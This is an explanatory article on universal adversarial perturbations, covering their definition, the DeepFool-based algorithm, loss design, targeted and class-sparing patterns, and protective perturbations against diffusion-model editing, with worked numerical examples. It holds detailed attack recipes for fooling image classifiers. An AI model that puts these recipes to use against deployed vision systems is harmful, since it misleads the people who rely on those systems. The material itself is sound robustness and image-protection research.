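# Universal adversarial perturbations: one pattern that fools many inputs, from image classifiers to the protection of images against generative models

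## What a universal perturbation is

A universal adversarial perturbation, or UAP, is a single faint pattern that makes a neural network go wrong on most of the images it is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for the leading image classifiers of the day. Researchers later used the idea to protect images. A photographer or artist adds a pattern to a picture before publishing it, so that an image generator does a poor job of altering it or copying its style. Most of these protective patterns are not universal, because the software computes a new one for each picture.

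### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for every label in a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 labels and a standard validation set of 50,000 images.

During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the right label. The gradient of that loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, that show whether raising each weight raises or lowers the loss. The gradient can also be calculated with respect to the picture's pixel values, with the weights held fixed. It then shows which way to nudge each pixel value to increase the loss.

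In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used gradients to look for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded on every sample they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every image "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

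A much cheaper recipe followed from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, J the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. These small moves matter because their effects can add up. A linear unit multiplies n pixel values by n weights of average size m and adds up the products. If the pattern follows the signs of the weights, the sum grows by ε·m·n. The effects of a random pattern of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are equal, such a pattern typically changes the sum by only ε·m·√n. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the aligned pattern therefore has about 388 times the effect of the random one.

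Later methods mostly repeat this step in smaller increments and trim the total back to the permitted size each time. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD). According to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), PGD differs from its predecessor only in starting from random noise instead of zero.

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each image, which requires access to the model's gradients each time. A universal perturbation is computed once, and anyone can then add it to new images.

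### The definition

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues look for a pattern v that meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for images x drawn from μ

An image x is a list of d numbers, one per pixel value, and the pattern v is a list of the same length. The images come from a distribution μ, in this case natural photographs, and k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x. ‖v‖ₚ is the size of the pattern under a chosen norm (a way of measuring size), and ξ is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. δ is the largest share of images whose label may stay the same. With δ = 0.1, the pattern must change the label on at least 90% of images.

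The probability in the second condition is taken over images. Since v is fixed and the classifier is deterministic, adding v to a particular image either always changes its label or never does. The conditions do not require v to be the smallest possible pattern or the only one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five quite different patterns for the same network by shuffling their training images.

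Under this definition, the perturbation can cause any wrong label. A targeted universal perturbation must instead satisfy P( k(x + v) = t ) ≥ 1 − δ, where t is one label chosen in advance.

Notation varies between papers, which causes confusion. Zhang and colleagues write ε for the budget. Another survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), uses δ for the pattern itself and α for the share of inputs it may fail to fool.

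### How large the pattern may be

Most published budgets use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed 10 under ℓ∞ or 2,000 under ℓ₂, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The images in their validation set have an average ℓ∞ norm of about 250 and an average ℓ₂ norm of about 50,000, so each budget is about 4% of the average image's norm.

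The two budgets still differ. A pattern that changes all 150,528 values by 10 has a length of 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880, which is nearly twice the ℓ₂ budget and close to 8% of the length of an average photo. A pattern of length 2,000 changes each value by only about 5 if it is spread evenly, but it could instead change about 61 values all the way from black to white, which would exceed the ℓ∞ cap. Length also depends on resolution. At 512×512 pixels, changing every value by 10 gives a length of about 8,870, so an ℓ₂ budget means little without the image size.

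A common ℓ∞ cap for classifiers is 10/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The cap limits how much each pixel value can change, but it doesn't determine how visible the pattern is. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, object that a fixed cap treats every region of a picture alike, whereas people notice changes more easily in smooth areas than in fine texture. Two patterns with the same cap can therefore differ greatly in visibility on the same photo.

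### What the fooling rate counts

The fooling rate is the share of images for which adding the pattern changes the predicted label. Under the ℓ∞ cap of 10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured rates between 77.8% and 93.7% on six networks, using images not used to compute the patterns. As a baseline, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, added random noise under the same cap, which changed between 8% and 13% of labels.

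The fooling rate measures how often the pattern changes a classifier's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct, so a fooling rate of 80% does not mean that accuracy falls by 80 points. The Inception-V3 network, for example, has 78% accuracy on ImageNet. It already mislabels 22% of the images, and some of the changed predictions will be among those. If the pattern corrects almost none of these errors, a fooling rate of 80% leaves accuracy somewhere between 0 and 20%, depending on how many of the unchanged predictions were correct. A fooling rate of 20% might not reduce accuracy at all, if the pattern only replaced wrong labels with other wrong labels.

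Mopuri and colleagues defend the fooling rate on the ground that it should capture how much the pattern disturbs the model, regardless of the model's accuracy. A poor classifier that is unaffected by the pattern rightly gets a low fooling rate. Judging how much a pattern damages a working system requires measuring accuracy as well. The original work had reported only fooling rates, so *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) measured accuracy on perturbed images.

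### White-box, black-box and surrogate

How impressive a fooling rate is depends on what the attacker knew about the model. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients. In a black-box setting, the attacker has neither, but can send the model many queries and learn from the answers, or compute the pattern on a surrogate, which is another model the attacker does have, and rely on the pattern transferring to the target.

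Papers differ on where to draw the line between white-box and black-box attacks. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, count a test as black-box only if the model under attack is not among the surrogates. They also reject the label "quasi-black-box" for an earlier attack whose makers had access to the parent of the fine-tuned model they were attacking, and class it as white-box. Mopuri and colleagues also require that the attacker lack the model's training data, so they call the cross-model tests of 2016 "semi white-box".

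Image protection is usually a black-box problem, because the person who publishes a photo does not know which generator a stranger will use. Yet Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRAGE* that most earlier protections need access to the model.

### Universal across what?

When Szegedy and colleagues called adversarial examples "somewhat universal", they meant that other networks, including some trained on different data, mislabelled the same altered picture, though each alteration was made for a single picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave "universal" its current technical meaning, one pattern for many images, and called patterns "doubly universal" if they also worked on other architectures.

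A pattern can also work across tasks. In X-Transfer, Huang and colleagues computed patterns on versions of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space, and tested them on image classification, retrieval, captioning and question answering. They also distinguished between testing a pattern on new images similar to those used to compute it and testing it on images from a different dataset, which is harder.

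For protection, *CMUA-Watermark* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest classification. It adds patterns ("watermarks") to face photos to spoil the output of deepfake software, and classifies patterns by whether they work on many images and whether they work against many models. The first three rows below are from its table. The fourth adds the combination it leaves out, with *UniDef*, a method presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, as an example.

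| Pattern | One pattern for many images | Works against several models |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image watermark | no | no |
| Universal watermark | yes | no |
| Cross-model universal watermark | yes | yes |
| *UniDef* | no | yes |

UniDef, short for "Universal Defense", makes a per-image perturbation with broad transfer, not a universal perturbation in the sense used here. "Universal" in its name means that it works across diffusion models and across tasks such as editing, video generation and 3D reconstruction. The algorithm in the supplement to *UniDef* starts from one clean image, runs 100 optimization steps with the perturbation capped at 16/255 and returns a protected copy of that image, so each new image needs its own 100 steps.

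The algorithm's inputs and outputs, rather than the paper's title, show whether a method is universal. A method is universal in the strict sense if it takes a set of images and returns a single pattern. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. The "cross-model" column needs a similar check. Huang and colleagues computed their watermark on the same four face-editing networks that appear in their main results, so those results do not show that it transfers to networks it was not computed on.

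### The parts of an image generator

Most of the recent work on protecting images concerns latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. In these models, an encoder compresses a picture x into a smaller block of numbers, the latent code z, and a decoder turns codes back into pictures. In the common early versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder reduces a 512×512 picture from 786,432 values to 16,384.

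The denoiser works on the codes. In training, the software blends a code with random noise g:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · g

As the step number t grows, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0, and the mixture zₜ goes from almost all code to almost all noise. Training teaches the denoiser to predict g from zₜ and t by reducing the squared error of its prediction. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. To edit an existing picture, it can start from a partly noised code of that picture, or give the denoiser the code as an extra input.

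A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, roughly one per word, which enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. At each location in the code, a layer scores how well that location matches each word, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes in information from the words in those proportions. This is how "red roof" affects the top of a house more than the lawn.

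Protective patterns are used against two kinds of misuse, editing and personalization. In editing, someone asks a generator to alter a published picture. The model's weights stay fixed, and the pattern has to spoil a single run. Ozden, Kara and colleagues (2026) address this case in *DiffVax*. They say existing methods take hours to protect even small batches because they optimize each image separately. In personalization, someone continues training a generator on a few photos or artworks until it can reproduce the person or the style. Sun, Liu and colleagues call this a diffusion finetuning attack in *Pretender*. Here the pattern has to corrupt what the model learns, so that its later pictures also come out badly. Newer tools skip this training and take a reference face directly as input. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *No Way To Steal My Face* that defences built for fine-tuning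 work poorly against these tools.

### Measuring changes in pictures

A generator returns a picture and no label, so the fooling rate no longer applies. Four measures take its place:

- PSNR, peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts the mean squared pixel difference between two images into decibels; higher means closer.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch; 1 means identical.
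- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the responses of a trained network to two images; higher means that they look more different.
- FID, Fréchet inception distance, compares the feature statistics of two whole sets of images; lower means more alike.

A pattern that moves every value by 10 gives a PSNR of about 28 decibels between the original and the protected copy.

Researchers use these measures to compare original images with protected ones, and also to compare edits of the originals with edits of the protected copies. The supplement to *UniDef* reports a PSNR of 26.86 for the first comparison, where a high value is good because it means the pattern is faint. For edits made with the model InstructPix2Pix, it reports 10.24, where a low value is supposed to show that the protection worked. The second number is harder to interpret, because two successful edits of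 the same photo can also differ a great deal if the generator starts from different noise.

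## Computing one pattern that fools a classifier

The definition sets two conditions for a universal perturbation v but gives no way of finding one. Random noise under the usual cap changes only about one label in ten, so guessing does not work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use an algorithm that takes one image at a time, finds the smallest change that would fool the network on that image, and adds it to a running total, which becomes the universal pattern. The method is white-box because it computes each change from the network's gradients.

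### The smallest push for a single image

The algorithm finds these changes with a method from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), published a year earlier. Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. The smallest change that alters an image's label is the shortest line from its point to a boundary.

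For a linear classifier with two labels, a formula gives this line exactly. Suppose the score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and the sign of f decides the label. The boundary is the flat surface where f = 0. It lies at a distance of |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ from the image, and the shortest change that reaches it is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

With w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, the distance is 10/5 = 2 and r is (−1.2, −1.6). Adding r brings the score to 10 − 3.6 − 6.4 = 0.

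The boundaries of a neural network are curved, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly. It computes the gradient at the image, treats the network as linear with those slopes, moves the image by the resulting r, and repeats these steps from the new point until the label changes.

With 1,000 labels, the current label has 999 rivals. For each rival, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary where the two labels' scores are equal, by dividing the gap between the scores by the length of the gap's gradient. It then moves the image towards the nearest boundary, which may not be the runner-up's. For example, if a rival is 3 points behind and the gap closes by 1 point per unit of distance, its boundary is 3 units away. If another rival is 8 points behind but the gap closes by 4 points per unit, its boundary is only 2 units away.

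The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 to carry the image across. It usually needs fewer than three steps. The resulting change is very small, though not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. On GoogLeNet, its average ℓ₂ length was 0.19% of the image's, while the one-step sign method needed 4.7% to fool 90% of the images. This difference matters for a universal pattern because a 4.7% change for one image would already exceed the ℓ₂ limit of about 4% for the whole pattern, which has to fool thousands of images.

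### Adding up the pushes

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through the training images in order.

1. Add the current v to image xᵢ and run the network. If the label already differs from the label of the clean image, go to the next image.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool on xᵢ + v to find the smallest extra push Δvᵢ that changes the label.
3. Add Δvᵢ to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget ξ, replace it with the nearest pattern that does not. This is called projection.
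5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole training set. Stop if it has reached the target 1 − δ. If not, make another pass.

If the pattern exceeds an ℓ₂ budget, projection multiplies every value by ξ/‖v‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection changes only the values outside the range from −ξ to ξ, setting each to the nearer limit.

In step 2, DeepFool starts from the image with v already added, so each push adds only the change still needed to fool the classifier on that image. Computing a separate perturbation for every clean image and summing them works much less well. On the CaffeNet network, the algorithm's pattern fooled 85% of images at a length of 2,000, while a sum of separate perturbations scaled to the same length fooled far fewer.

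Like the fooling rate, the algorithm does not use the images' correct labels. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) suggests a variant that pushes an image only while the network still labels it correctly. Pushing an image that the network already gets wrong is unnecessary and might even correct the mistake. This makes the variant a better choice than the original for lowering accuracy, though not for achieving a high fooling rate.

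### A worked example

A two-dimensional example with three images shows the arithmetic. Positions are measured relative to each image, so all three images sit at the origin. Each image has one straight boundary at a distance of 1, in the direction (1, 0) for image 1, (0.8, 0.6) for image 2 and (0, 1) for image 3. A pattern's reach towards a boundary is its inner product with that direction, and the pattern fools the classifier on an image if its reach is 1 or more. The budget is an ℓ₂ length of 1.6, and the example leaves out the extra 2%.

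| Image | Reach before the push | Push | v after the push | Length of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | (0.16, 0.12) | (1.16, 0.12) | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.12 | (0, 0.88) | (1.16, 1.00) | 1.53 |

The pattern made for image 1 already covers 0.8 of the distance to image 2's boundary, so the push for image 2 has a length of only 0.2. After one pass, the reach is 1.16 for image 1, 1.53 for image 2 and 1.00 for image 3. The pattern fools all three within the budget, without projection.

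A slightly shorter pattern would also have worked. Fooling image 1 requires a first coordinate of at least 1, and fooling image 3 requires a second coordinate of at least 1, so any vector that fools both has a length of at least √2, or about 1.41. The vector (1, 1) has exactly this length and also fools image 2. The algorithm's answer is 8% longer but still within the budget.

With a budget of 1.2, which is less than 1.41, no pattern can fool all three images, but the algorithm does worse than it could. After the step for image 2, the pattern is (1.16, 0.12), which fits the budget and fools two of the three images. The push for image 3 then increases the length to 1.53, and projection shrinks the pattern to (0.91, 0.78), which fools only image 2. In later passes the pattern shifts back and forth between images 1 and 3 without reaching either boundary. The algorithm checks the fooling rate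 only at the end of a pass, so it would run forever even with a target of two thirds, although its pattern was good enough after the second step. Saving the best pattern found so far avoids this problem.

A larger budget does not resolve every conflict. Suppose the budget is 1.6 again and there is a fourth image, whose boundary lies at distance 1 in the direction (−1, 0), opposite to that of image 1. The algorithm reaches this image with v = (1.16, 1.00), adds a push of (−2.16, 0) and arrives at (−1, 1). The new pattern fools the classifier on images 3 and 4 but no longer on images 1 and 2. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* identifies this as a weakness of the method, because an update can undo earlier successes and the algorithm may need several passes. In this example, no pattern of any length works on both image 1 and image 4. Real images have boundaries with hundreds of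 other labels, which gives the algorithm more ways to avoid such a conflict.

Dai and Shu (2019) note in *Fast-UAP* that the shortest push for an image may point partly against the pattern built so far, so adding it makes the pattern grow slowly or even shrink. They instead choose the push that lines up best with the current pattern, even if it is longer.

### What the 2016 experiment found

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns for six networks and both budgets, using 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per label. They tested the patterns on the 50,000 validation images. The table gives the fooling rates in percent, first on the images used to compute the pattern and then on the validation images.

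| Network | ℓ₂ budget 2,000: training / validation | ℓ∞ budget 10: training / validation |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4 / 85.6 | 93.1 / 93.3 |
| VGG-F | 85.9 / 87.0 | 93.8 / 93.7 |
| VGG-16 | 90.7 / 90.3 | 78.5 / 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 86.9 / 84.5 | 77.8 / 77.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9 / 82.0 | 80.8 / 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7 / 88.5 | 85.4 / 84.0 |

The two rates in each cell differ by at most 2.4 percentage points, so a pattern computed from 10,000 images works about as well on new photos as on those images. The choice of norm matters more. VGG-16 is the easiest of the six networks to fool under the ℓ₂ budget but the second hardest under the ℓ∞ budget, so a claim that one network is more robust than another must specify the norm.

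A universal pattern that fools a classifier on most images is about 20 times as long as a pattern made for one image. DeepFool's average perturbation for a single image on GoogLeNet is 0.19% of the image's length, or roughly 100 on the scale where the universal budget is 2,000.

The method also takes a lot of computing. DeepFool needed about 0.8 seconds per image for GoogLeNet on a graphics card of the time, so a pass in which all 10,000 images needed a push would have taken more than two hours. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowness to handling one image at a time and to DeepFool itself, which is among the slower single-image methods. Later methods, such as the one in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replace the DeepFool step with a simple gradient update.

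Newer methods have surpassed the fooling rates reported in 2016. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on five networks, where the original rates average 82.5% and the newest method averages 95.9% under the same cap on perturbation size.

### Different patterns for the same network

The order of the images affects the result. In the worked example, the order 1, 2, 3 gave (1.16, 1.00). The order 3, 2, 1 gives (1.00, 1.24), which also fools the classifier on all three images and stays within the budget of 1.6. Starting with images 3 and 1 gives (1, 1), and image 2 then needs no push.

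These answers all point in much the same direction in two dimensions, but they can differ far more in 150,528 dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five patterns for GoogLeNet by shuffling, and any two of them have a normalized inner product of at most 0.1. The normalized inner product is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for patterns at right angles, and 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. If two patterns each change every pixel value by 10, up or down, an inner product of 0.1 means that they change 55% of the values in the same direction, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The five patterns still look similar in texture.

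Someone who needs several patterns can therefore get them by reshuffling the images used to compute them. A defender's filter that recognizes one known pattern may miss the next. Retraining a network on a pool of ten patterns also left it largely vulnerable to a new one.

### How many training images it takes

The 10,000 images are a small part of ImageNet's training set, and the 2016 experiment also included smaller samples. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per label, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) reports that a fooling rate of 50% requires around 2,000 images. Dai and Shu needed about 6,500 images to reach 60% on another network, ResNet-50.

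Such figures vary a good deal between laboratories. Three later groups ran the 2016 algorithm again as a baseline for their own methods, with the same cap of 10. These are the validation fooling rates for GoogLeNet:

| Who ran the algorithm | 10,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 78.9% | over 30% |
| Dai and Shu | 87.0% | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 74.5% | 16.6% |
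| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 55.0% | 15.9% |

The third row comes from *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). With 10,000 images, the highest and lowest rates differ by 32 points, although the algorithm and network are nominally the same. Differences in the network's weights, the number of passes and the stopping rule could all contribute. A baseline in a new paper may therefore be much weaker than the original, so readers should compare it with the 2016 figure before believing a claimed improvement.

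Both re-runs with 500 images gave about half the original figure. A rate of 16% is close to what random noise achieves, so the algorithm almost failed in these two tests. GoogLeNet was the worst case, but Liu and colleagues also measured a low average, 28.7%, over five networks.

A small training set is evidently enough to compute a strong pattern, but the 2016 algorithm makes poor use of it. With 500 images, the newer method of Liu and colleagues averaged 78.6% on the same five networks. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes another method, based on the network's internal responses, that passed 60% with only 64 images.

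Using more images to compute the pattern raises the fooling rate at first, but the rate levelled off in experiments by Liu and colleagues and in others by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

### When the pattern does not work

A pattern computed from too few images may work only on those images. In the worked example, a pattern computed from image 1 alone would be (1, 0). It fools the classifier on image 1, falls 0.2 short on image 2 and has no effect on image 3. A real pattern has 150,528 adjustable values, so it can easily fit details specific to a few photos.

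*Semantic Router* (2025) reports a large gap between success on training images and success on new ones, though for models that take both images and text instead of classifiers. A universal perturbation computed on ten images succeeded almost every time on those ten. On new images it succeeded only 10% of the time against the model LLaVA, in the setting that confined the perturbation to a frame. With 50 training images, the success rate on new images rose to 95%. The attack had a different goal and a different kind of budget, so 50 is no guide to how many images a 1,000-label classifier requires, but such a gap is a warning sign for classifiers too.

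Comparing the fooling rate on the training images with the rate on images set aside before starting can reveal the problem. If the rate is high on the training images and low on the others, more training images or more varied ones should help. The algorithm's stopping rule cannot detect this gap because it uses only the training images.

A low rate on both groups may instead mean that the budget is too small for the target, as it was in the example at 1.2. When Dai and Shu ran the 2016 algorithm on seven networks with a cap of 10, it never reached 80% on three of them. If 80% had been the only stopping condition, those three runs would never have ended. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) therefore also stops after a maximum number of iterations. A run that stops this way still returns a pattern, but the pattern itself doesn't show that it missed the target,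 so the fooling rate has to be checked separately.

Before raising the budget, it is worth checking whether the pushes and the projection use the same norm. The 2016 algorithm always looks for the push with the smallest ℓ₂ length, even when the budget is an ℓ∞ cap. The linear classifier from earlier, with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, shows what can happen. Its shortest push is (−1.2, −1.6). Under a cap of 1.5, projection cuts this to (−1.2, −1.5), the score stops at 0.4, and the label stays as it was. DeepFool also has an ℓ∞ version, which moves every value by the same amount:

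r = −f(x) · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, is 7. Each value moves by 10/7, or about 1.43, which is under the cap and brings the score to 0. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* recommends matching the two norms in this way. It conjectures that this benefits universal patterns but does not test the conjecture.

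## Choosing the loss, the training images and the method

The 2016 algorithm computes each push for one image, ignoring its effect on the others. Most later methods score the pattern on many images at once and adjust it to improve the score. Users of these methods have to choose the score, or loss, and the images on which to measure it.

### Gradient ascent on an average loss

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues describe the simplest version in *Universal Adversarial Training*. They look for the pattern v that makes the network's average loss over N training images as large as possible within the budget ξ:

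maximize (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label yᵢ. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.9. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take yᵢ to be the label the network gives to the clean image. This choice matches the definition of the fooling rate and requires no labelled data.

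The algorithm works through the training images in small random batches, typically of about 100.

1. Add v to every image in the batch and compute the gradient of each image's loss with respect to v.
2. Average these gradients.
3. Move each value of v by a fixed step, up or down, according to the sign of the average.
4. If v exceeds the budget, project it back as in the 2016 algorithm.

Shafahi and colleagues compared this method with the 2016 algorithm on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with ten passes and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Their pattern lowered GoogLeNet's validation accuracy from 69.7% to 19.8% and took 8 minutes to compute. The 2016 algorithm took 164 minutes and lowered accuracy only to 40.7%.

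The rule for turning gradients into steps matters too. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos with ten labels, steps proportional to the raw gradient reduced a network's accuracy to 42.6%, while steps that used only the gradient's sign reduced it to 13.8%. Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each value separately, did about as well as sign steps.

### Why the loss needs a cap

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average. Suppose pattern A raises the loss to 70 on one image out of ten and leaves it at 0.2 on the other nine. Pattern B raises the loss to 7 on eight images and leaves it at 0.2 on two. The average is 7.18 for A and 5.64 for B, so maximizing the average would favor A, even though A fools the network on only one image and B fools it on eight.

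Shafahi and colleagues therefore replace ℓ with min(ℓ, β), where β is a fixed cap. With β = 9, the average for A falls to 1.08, while the average for B stays at 5.64. In their tests on Inception-V3, a cap of 9 produced stronger patterns than no cap.

A cap of 9 is safe for a classifier with 1,000 labels. The top label always has a probability of at least 1/1,000, so its loss is at most about 6.9. When the loss reaches 9, the classifier has already changed the image's label, and raising the loss further has no benefit.

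The gradients make the problem worse. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the label's score is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives that label. The size of the slope is only 0.01 for an image that the network still classifies correctly with 99% confidence, but close to 1 for an image it already gets badly wrong. Without a cap on the loss, the images that already fool the network therefore tend to have the most influence on the updates.

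Taking the logarithm of the loss also limits the influence of large losses. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) maximize the logarithm of the cross-entropy, so raising an image's loss from 10 to 20 counts the same as raising it from 1 to 2.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a pattern has four values, currently (9.5, −3, 2, 0), with a budget of 10, a step of 1 and a loss cap of 9. The batch contains three images.

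| Image | Loss | Gradient with respect to v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | (0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3) |
| 2 | 1.0 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) |
| 3 | 12.0 | (0.6, −0.8, −0.9, 0.1) |

Image 3's loss is above the cap, so small changes to v do not alter its capped loss, and its gradient counts as zero. The average gradient is then (0.10, 0.07, 0.10, −0.13), with signs (+, +, +, −). The step gives (10.5, −2, 3, −1), and cutting the first value back to 10 gives (10, −2, 3, −1). Judging by the gradients, the loss rises by about 0.4 on image 1 and 0.65 on image 2.

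Without the cap, the average is (0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1), and the new pattern is (10, −4, 1, −1). The loss on image 3 rises from 12 to about 14, which is useless, and the loss on image 2 falls by about 0.35.

### Getting more from few images

Plain ascent on the average loss works much less well with few images. DM-UAP, the 2025 method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, compensates by making the task harder before each update to the pattern. It first adjusts a temporary copy of the network's weights to lower the loss on the clean batch, then adjusts the images to lower it further. It then updates the pattern to raise the loss on the adjusted network and images, for which the original labels are more secure. The permitted adjustments start small and grow with each pass.

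The same paper compares several methods on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The table gives the average white-box fooling rate over these five networks on the 50,000 validation images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The times are for VGG-16.

| Method | 10,000 images | 500 images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 69.4% | 27.1% | not given |
| Generator network (Poursaeed and colleagues) | 81.9% | 56.5% | not given |
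| Mini-batch ascent (Shafahi and colleagues) | 91.7% | 60.4% | 28 min |
| Gradient aggregation (Liu and colleagues) | 94.5% | 77.9% | 89 min |
| AT-UAP, which adjusts only the images | 94.7% | 86.6% | 73 min |
| DM-UAP | 95.9% | 92.3% | 141 min |

With 10,000 images, DM-UAP takes five times as long as plain ascent and gains 4 points. With 500 images, it gains 32 points and averages slightly higher than plain ascent does with 10,000.

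### Steering towards one label

A targeted pattern needs a loss that falls as the target label t becomes more likely:

minimize (1/N) · Σᵢ −ln pₜ(xᵢ + v)

Here pₜ is the probability of the target label, and the algorithm steps against the gradient instead of along it. This loss cannot fall below zero, so each image can lower the average by only a limited amount.

Poursaeed and colleagues used the logarithm of this loss to compute targeted patterns for Inception-V3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Over ten randomly chosen targets, the network gave the target label to 52.0% of validation images on average, and to 74.1% when the target was "soccer ball". Their untargeted pattern for the same network had a fooling rate of 82.7%, so the attack succeeded much less often when it had to produce one particular label. The targeted patterns contain visible shapes that resemble the target.

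### Sparing chosen classes

A pattern that disrupts every class is easy to notice. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compute class-discriminative patterns, which are meant to change the predicted labels of images from some classes and leave the rest alone. They call the attacked classes "targeted", although the pattern may push those images to any wrong label.

The method minimizes the sum of two losses. If c is the label of the clean image, s the network's scores and p_c the probability of label c, they are:

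- for attacked classes: max(0, s_c − max over j ≠ c of s_j)
- for spared classes: −ln p_c

The first loss is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. It is zero once another label scores at least as high, so an image that has already changed its label has no further influence. The second loss keeps the original label likely.

The training set has to include images from both the attacked classes and the others, in the right proportion. In one test, the researchers attacked five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. When they trained only on images from those five, accuracy fell by 63 points on the attacked classes but also by 54 on the others. Random batches from all classes contained so few images from the attacked classes that accuracy fell by only 8 points on those classes and 2 on the others. When half of each batch came from each group, the drops were 49 and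 17 points.

Such patterns therefore only partly spare the other classes. On ImageNet, with a larger budget of 15, a pattern against three aircraft classes lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 78.7 points on aircraft and 16.1 on everything else. A pattern against three classes of space objects lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 20.0 points on those classes and almost as much, 18.5 points, on everything else. The validation set has only 150 images for three classes, so small differences between such figures mean little.

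### Overloading the network's layers

Someone who has a model's weights may not have suitable photos. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, feed the network the pattern alone and maximize its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Their loss is

L = −log( ā₁(v) · ā₂(v) · … · ā_K(v) )

where āᵢ(v) is the mean activation in layer i and K is the number of layers used. A pattern that sets off strong, meaningless activations should also drown out the useful ones when it is on top of a photo. Because of the product, doubling a mean activation of 0.1 counts as much as doubling one of 10, so the algorithm cannot neglect any layer.

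With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the fooling rate was 80.9% on CaffeNet, 56.4% on GoogLeNet and 43.6% on VGG-19. Computing the pattern took one to two minutes and used no photos, but Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version to keep. "Data-free" often means only that the pattern is computed without photos.

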